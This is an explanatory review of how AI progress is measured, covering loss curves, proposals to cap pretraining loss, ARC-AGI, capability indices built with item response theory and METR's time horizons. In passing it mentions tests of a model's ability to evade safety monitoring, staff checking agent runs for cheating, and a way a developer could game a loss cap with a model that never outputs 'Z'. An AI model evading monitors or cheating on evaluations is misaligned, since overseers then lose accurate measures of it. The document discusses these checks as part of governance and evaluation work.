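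One explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does part of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat.

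The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives some evidence of the stall. It describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more computation and which OpenAI soon retired.

The figures are also consistent with a backlog. METR's two slopes add up to a fall of about 0.19 over the four years from late 2022, or 0.047 a year. A company that improved steadily at that rate would have reached the same endpoint without a break in the trend. The endpoints therefore can't distinguish a backlog from permanently faster research, but the two explanations imply different slopes for 2027. If the steep slope reflects a backlog, the fall should slow towards something like 0.05 a year once the backlog runs out. If research has become permanently faster, the steep slope should continue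 or get steeper.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. A less distinct change is what one would expect if a backlog explains much of OpenAI's break. But a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up as well, so one company's recovery probably doesn't account for all of the acceleration. Because the two companies use different datasets, outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

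Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had estimated, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). This suggests that its recent gains came more from better methods than people had assumed.

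### Why capability scores did not jump

A sevenfold acceleration in learning might be expected to show up in tests of what models can do. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models helps to explain how this is possible. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and Faisal reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
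|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores lower than o1 and o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

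In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. As Techkoll summarises the idea, a model that makes good use of a long chain of reasoning can do better on benchmarks even if its base model has barely improved. Capability indices, unlike loss, reflect this kind of progress because they let models write as much as they need. The balance between gains from pretraining and gains from reasoning has also shifted over time at OpenAI. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year, and better reasoning accounts for 12 of those points in 2025 but only 4 in 2026. Pretraining's contribution could then grow from 2 points to 10 without changing the index's overall trend.

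METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the timing of earlier breaks fits it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 doubling of the ECI's slope to OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was flat at that point. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same effect.

Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the index best. This may be because developers haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Testing old and new models with the same fixed allowance of output tokens would check METR's idea more directly. If the idea is right, those scores should follow loss more closely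 than the usual scores do.

### Using loss to limit development

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. One advantage of using loss for this purpose is that it has kept changing as benchmarks saturated. Developers can also use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

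Kaplan supports sharing the data but doubts that loss can serve as the limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Under a cap of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Kaplan also expects developers to adapt to a cap. They might train smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

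The same difficulty affects rules based on computation. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the route to more advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training turn computation into capability at different rates, so a single threshold can't mark the same level of capability for all of them.

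The end of a pause could be dangerous if researchers had kept making progress during it. If OpenAI's loss would otherwise fall by 0.156 a year, and its researchers kept working during a six-month cap, the company could lower its loss by 0.078 when the cap ended. At the 2022–2025 pace, that drop would take three and a half years. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) therefore proposes restricting research on training methods as well.

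They also show how a company could cheat with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test makes the average loss infinite, and an extremely capable model appears to have learned nothing. Auditors would catch this trick, but it is harder to say what counts as cheating when a company changes its tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at once.

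Larsen and colleagues still think a cap on loss would be better than nothing, since it would slow one source of progress and give developers a standard to improve on. But they consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on loss alone would come too late. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of a model's ability to evade safety monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies to check the results.

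### Learning a new skill from few examples

A low loss shows that a model has learned a great deal, but not how much data it needed. François Chollet made this the centre of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had. Leaving out some details, his formula is:

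intelligence = average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts to learn.
- Experience is the relevant information that it receives while learning.
- The difficulty of generalising is how far the test situations differ from the ones in which it learned.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the first is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 times as intelligent on this measure. Chollet divides by the sum of priors and experience because a developer can otherwise raise a system's skill by programming in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. A high score at chess may reflect the programmers' knowledge of chess more than the program's ability to learn.

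People seem to be far more sample-efficient than language models, meaning that they need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on about 9 billion tokens, around 70 times as much, and *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) refers to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest current models. The comparison is unfair to models because they learn far more facts than any child, and because a child also learns from sight, sound and touch and starts with priors from evolution that nobody knows how to measure. The same problem makes Chollet's formula difficult to apply, since it requires the total of a system's prior knowledge, which no one can calculate for a brain or a large neural network.

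### ARC-AGI

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoids the calculation by trying to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has to produce the right result for a new grid, cell by cell. The puzzles need only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

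The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes the cost per puzzle next to the score. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder rules, although for each puzzle, at least two people found the solution within two attempts.

| Test | Model | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (preview, high effort) | December 2024 | 88% | About $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
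| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

On the first test, the score hardly changed in a year while the cost fell by a factor of nearly 400, so a chart of scores alone would show a plateau. On the second, the score rose by 30 points in about two months, so by early 2026 that test was also becoming less able to distinguish between the best models.

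These results don't clearly show efficient learning in Chollet's sense. The puzzles limit the examples a model gets during the test but not its earlier experience. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and any developer can generate thousands of similar ones. Cost per task measures a different kind of efficiency, which is how much computation the model uses to find an answer. A model could become a hundred times cheaper to run and still need as many examples to learn as before.

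Even so, a model that solves puzzles with rules new to it has learned something from three examples. A forecaster who cares about what the model can do may not need to know whether the skill came from a better way of learning or from vast experience with similar puzzles. The difference matters when forecasting how the model will do on work unlike anything in its training data, because only a better way of learning would help there.

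### Going out to get the data

In the first two versions of the test, the examples are already chosen. A scientist usually has to choose them, and choosing well can save a lot of work. Suppose a material fails at and above some unknown setting on a dial with 1,000 settings. An experimenter who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the first failing setting in 10 tests, while one who tries the settings in random order needs about 670 on average. Loss cannot detect this ability, because a base model doesn't choose the text it is given.

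ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, tests it with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person. The ratio is squared, so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

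At launch, people could finish all the games, and the leading models scored below 1%. The squaring makes that result look somewhat worse than it is, since a model could finish every level slowly and still score 1%. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the launch scores are useful mainly as a baseline. The design is still good for forecasting because an AI can't get a high score by trying everything.

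Real experiments are messier than games. The experimenter with the dial already knew that it mattered, but a researcher may have to choose among hundreds of possible causes. Claude Mythos 5 struggled with such choices in METR's open-ended research task.

Machines have run complete cycles of experiments in narrow areas for many years. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose experiments to test them, carried them out and interpreted the results. Adam worked within a model of yeast metabolism that people had given it. Language models could extend the method to areas where nobody has listed the possible hypotheses in advance, and they don't need a robot for experiments on software.

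### Keeping what is learned

Information from an experiment is of lasting use only if the system retains it. A language model's weights (its internal settings) normally stay fixed after training. The model can learn from material in its current conversation or task, but it loses what it learned when that material is gone. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

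Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after deployment. Developers can approximate it by letting a model keep notes and consult them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills. A person can't learn to play the violin by rereading notes from earlier lessons. Developers can also keep updating the weights, but a neural network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it had learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

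A suitable test would give a system a long series of related jobs and measure how much it improves. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes errors on 20% of a company's invoices in its first week and 5% in its tenth. Testers wipe the memory of an identical system every night, and it still makes errors on 19% in the tenth week. Memory then accounts for 14 of the 15 percentage points of improvement. Most benchmarks can't detect this kind of learning, because models start each question with no memory of the previous ones.

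Continual learning could also change the pace of progress abruptly. If 1,000 copies of a model each spent a day in a different office, and developers could combine what the copies had learned, every copy would start the next day with almost three years of varied experience. Developers would not have to wait for a new generation of models to get this improvement. A forecaster who extends trends from models with fixed weights would miss the change.

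### Forecasts in which data set the limit

The clearest forecast of a data shortage is for text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that models would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computation, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. If developers run short of new text and synthetic text (text written by models) can't replace it, the larger source of improvement will stall, though Patel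 and Han have no particular reason to think that synthetic text can't replace it.

Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models. They also point out that better model designs made huge training runs possible, a benefit their comparison leaves out. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is evidence against an early shortage, though a company could postpone a shortage by working through a backlog.

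Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) expected electricity and chips to constrain training before data did. Ord focuses on a different limit, the time needed to get from one AI system to its successor. Explosive growth towards infinity requires that time to shrink towards zero, however good each improvement is.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel treated continual learning as the bottleneck. He argued that models would remain hard to use as employees as long as they couldn't build up knowledge of a job, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. This forecast could be off by many years if notes and longer inputs turn out to be good enough substitutes for continual learning.

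AI may also relieve some of these shortages. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by testing one mixture after another. In coding and mathematics, models produce new training material every time they attempt a problem that a computer can check. Medicine has no equivalent source of data. If a question depends on how 10,000 patients fare over five years, even a model that learns perfectly from every record has to wait five years for the data.

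## Combining many tests into one capability score

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and mathematics. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. They summarise it with one number per person, the general factor or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores across a diverse set of tests. An IQ score is an estimate of something close to *g*.

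AI models show a similar pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability number and checked how well it predicted the model's scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, their method accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. Summarizing a model with one number therefore loses fairly little information about how it does on tests like these.

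The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that many unrelated abilities could produce these correlations, without a single mechanism behind all the scores. Suppose there are 1,000 independent skills and every test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 skills, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.5, even though nobody has any general ability.

Scores on different AI tests can also correlate because models improve over time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to get more computation and better training, which raises most of their scores at once. A high correlation across models from several years is therefore weak evidence that improving one ability would improve the rest.

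### Weights set by judgement

The simplest way to build an index is to choose some tests, decide how much each should count, and take the average. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which it launched in October. The index has four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Typical work | Tests and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Business projects with many source files | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
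| Coding | Changes to real open-source software | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Research tasks on a computer, hard physics problems | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | Expert exam questions, factual recall without inventing answers | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Anyone can see what goes into the score and disagree with it. The weights matter most when models have similar scores. Suppose one model scores 70 in coding and 50 in the other three categories, and another scores 56 in all four. With equal weights, the second model leads 56 to 55. If coding counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, the first leads 58 to 56. At launch, the top three models scored 58, 57 and 55. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests, and five other models led the other six.

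Changing the tests can also move the results considerably. Artificial Analysis put the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader. The gap may have widened partly because Artificial Analysis removed easy questions. For CritPt, it started with 70 physics questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both can solve all 30 dropped questions, the gap on the full set is 15 points.

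A forecaster can't join the new scores to the old ones to make a trend. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI progress, stopped using the index in November because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. It calculates the Progress Index with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

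### Weights fitted from data

In the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. This adds little when every AI model takes the same test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that ranking AI models by their Rasch ability gives the same order as ranking them by average score. IRT becomes useful when AI models have taken different tests, because it can adjust for each test's difficulty.

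The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks, using the method from a paper by Ho and colleagues. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

 

The formula is:

score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- Capability belongs to the model, and is the same for every benchmark.
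- Difficulty belongs to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals it scores 50%.
- Slope also belongs to the benchmark. On a steep one, a small rise in capability produces a large rise in score.

Suppose model A scores 88% and model B scores 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic function gives 88% when its input is 2 and 27% when its input is −1, so A's capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and B's is 1 unit below it, a gap of 3 units. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

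Now suppose A scores 50% on a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and model C scores 73%. C is one unit above A, and so four units above B, although B and C have no test in common. The formula also predicts that C would score 95% on the easier benchmark and B would score 5% on the harder one.

In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust all of them together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A few results from Epoch AI show how overlapping tests link old models to new ones:

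| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139 | – | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

The fit does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water. If B in the example were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and A were GPT-5, three units would equal 20 points and C would score about 157.

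Fitted weights still depend on judgement, because someone chooses the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### The pace of progress and the forecast to 2028

Ho and colleagues used their own units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times, the median pace hardly changed.

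They also estimated how much of the improvement came from better training methods. Models in the same Llama family share a training recipe but were trained with different amounts of computation, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation adds. After allowing for this, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, equivalent to the computation needed to reach a given capability falling about sixfold each year. The estimates from different families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

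Extending the trend for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which would take two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The paper converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its formula implies 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is more than a year of full-time work.

Progress has so far been faster than that forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. It came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, a pace of about 19 points a year.

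### Detecting an acceleration

Forecasters want to know quickly if progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, they could detect the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Suppose a forecaster checks 100 periods, and progress speeds up in 20 of them. Even if the method detects all 20 speedups, it also raises about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods. Only 20 of the roughly 50 alarms, or 40%, are then real, so an alarm is a reason to look for other evidence.

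On real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the analysis with the ECI and data from December 2021 to December 2025. It again placed the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The uncertainty is large because only 17 models set a new record in that period. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

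Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these came out in September 2024, after that interval ends. The fitting method may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI required the two trend lines to meet at the break, so they could fit a sudden jump only by steepening before it. Its later analysis found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster pace.

### Whether the mix of tests created the break

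The break could also come from a change in what the tests measure. Many of the older benchmarks in the collection test common sense, reading or general knowledge, while many newer ones require long chains of reasoning. Suppose models steadily improve by 8 points a year at knowledge and 16 at reasoning. An index that relies on knowledge tests until 2024 and reasoning tests afterwards would start rising twice as fast, even though progress had not sped up in either ability.

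Epoch AI's cross-checks address part of this objection. METR's time horizon, which comes from a separate set of mostly software tasks, sped up by 40% in October 2024. An index that Epoch AI built only from mathematics questions also accelerated, and a shift from knowledge to reasoning can't easily explain that. WeirdML V2, the restricted programming test, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

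Models probably started improving faster at mathematics and programming. How much faster their general capability improved is less certain, because the estimate depends on how heavily the index relies on those subjects.

### Tests chosen to separate the latest models

Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that top models haven't saturated. This keeps the index informative, but it favours tests on which the latest models differ. The fitted slope should correct for this, because a benchmark that separates models sharply gets a steep slope, which makes each percentage point count for less. But this correction needs results from many models, which new benchmarks lack. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the fit gives it 1, models that score 73% and 27% appear two units apart instead of one.

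Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks because most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

Developers may also train for well-known benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers had reported in their announcements with ones those developers hadn't reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

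### Equal steps from an assumed curve

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on using a logistic curve to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a curve with a slope of 1, raising a score from 88% to 98% takes about four times as much extra capability as raising it from 27% to 37%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, both gains would take the same amount. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve.

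Using many benchmarks limits the possible spacings between scores only slightly, because each benchmark has its own slope. If someone stretched the top of the scale, shallower slopes for the hardest benchmarks could offset most of the change.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the spacing between models' scores can matter, even when their order is secure. Zhu used a similar index to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, and got 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate.

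The spacing is least certain near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, and 100% would require infinite capability. This has mattered more since Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the index in November. Barry (2026) presents the new version in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on which slightly lower number replaces a perfect score.

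Differences in index scores don't always match people's impressions either. Many users found the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the later improvement was over one and a half times as large. They suggest that it felt gradual because there were many releases in between, and that their scores for early models are less reliable.

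### Indices with several axes

A single score can't show that each of two models is better than the other at something. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. In much the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern, after general capability, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

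IRT can handle this by giving each model several abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability:

score = logistic(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)

Suppose one model has abilities of 3 in coding and 1 in vision, and another has 1 and 3. On a pure coding test with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 2, they score 73% and 27%. On a similar vision test, the scores are reversed. On a test of the same difficulty that gives each ability a weight of one half, both score 50%. An index built from tests like this last one would give the two models the same score.

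Fitting extra axes requires much more data. The single-axis fit by Ho and colleagues estimates 253 numbers from 1,324 scores. With four axes and the same models and benchmarks, it would have to estimate about 900, and very different sets of abilities could fit the scores equally well. Results for individual questions would help, and Ai2's *BenchMIRT* uses them to identify which capabilities each benchmark measures.

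Safety tests show why separate scores can be worth the effort. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A single safety score could rise because models refused more requests, even if they were no more truthful.

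Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Because Epoch AI scales every subject to the general index, the higher mathematics score means that the model is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, not that AI is better at mathematics than at other subjects.

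Measuring abilities on separate axes can change a forecast considerably. Suppose the best model scores 155 overall, the general index rises 14 points a year, and a forecaster expects some job to become automatable at 170. On the general trend, the model will reach 170 in 13 months. But if the job depends mainly on one ability, in which the model scores 148 and gains 8 points a year, it will take 33 months to reach 170.

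## Measuring AI by the length of task it can complete

A score of 155 on the ECI means little to someone who doesn't know the index. METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed in about half its attempts at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. METR ignores the model's running time when it calculates a horizon. It finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

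### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228: 66 that take people no more than about 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, 157 longer software tasks, and five substantial problems in machine-learning research. Each has instructions and a program that scores the result.
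2. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in 40 and 90 minutes, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. A third person who fails doesn't affect it.
3. The AI attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating.
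4. A computer fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to task length.
5. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve in the fourth step has this formula:

probability of success = logistic(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

The horizon and the slope are the two numbers that the computer adjusts to fit each model's results. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

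odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^slope

Suppose the best fit for a model is a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. Its odds of completing a 30-minute task are 120 ÷ 30 = 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If the slope were 0.5, success would fall off more gradually, and the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes even though the 50% horizon would still be two hours. Real models can also have a wide gap between the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

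An employer might want to know the 99% horizon, which would be 73 seconds for the model in the table. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the tasks that it sometimes solves.

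METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and hard to divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

### From an hour to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025, after finding that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether models would succeed at it. The paper suggests this is because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge each step required.

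The table shows how the longest measured horizon has grown. METR supplied the figures up to May 2026. The November figures come from the news site The Information (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | 28 to 94 minutes | 7 months since 2019 |
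| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | – | 3.6 months |

Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold in a year. At 3.6 months, they grow tenfold.

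Some of the apparent speed-up comes from changes to the tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the same models then had different horizons. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks (four doublings) and 59 times as long on the new ones (almost six). OpenAI released the two models 21 months apart, so the doubling time between them is about five months on the old tasks and about three and a half on the new ones.

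With METR's new task suite, the estimated doubling time across all models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A forecaster who compared the two estimates without knowing that the tasks had changed could mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster progress.

Even so, progress in 2026 surprised people who knew the measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half her central estimate within weeks. By November, the longest horizon had reached a working week, close to the top of her range, though on a different set of tasks.

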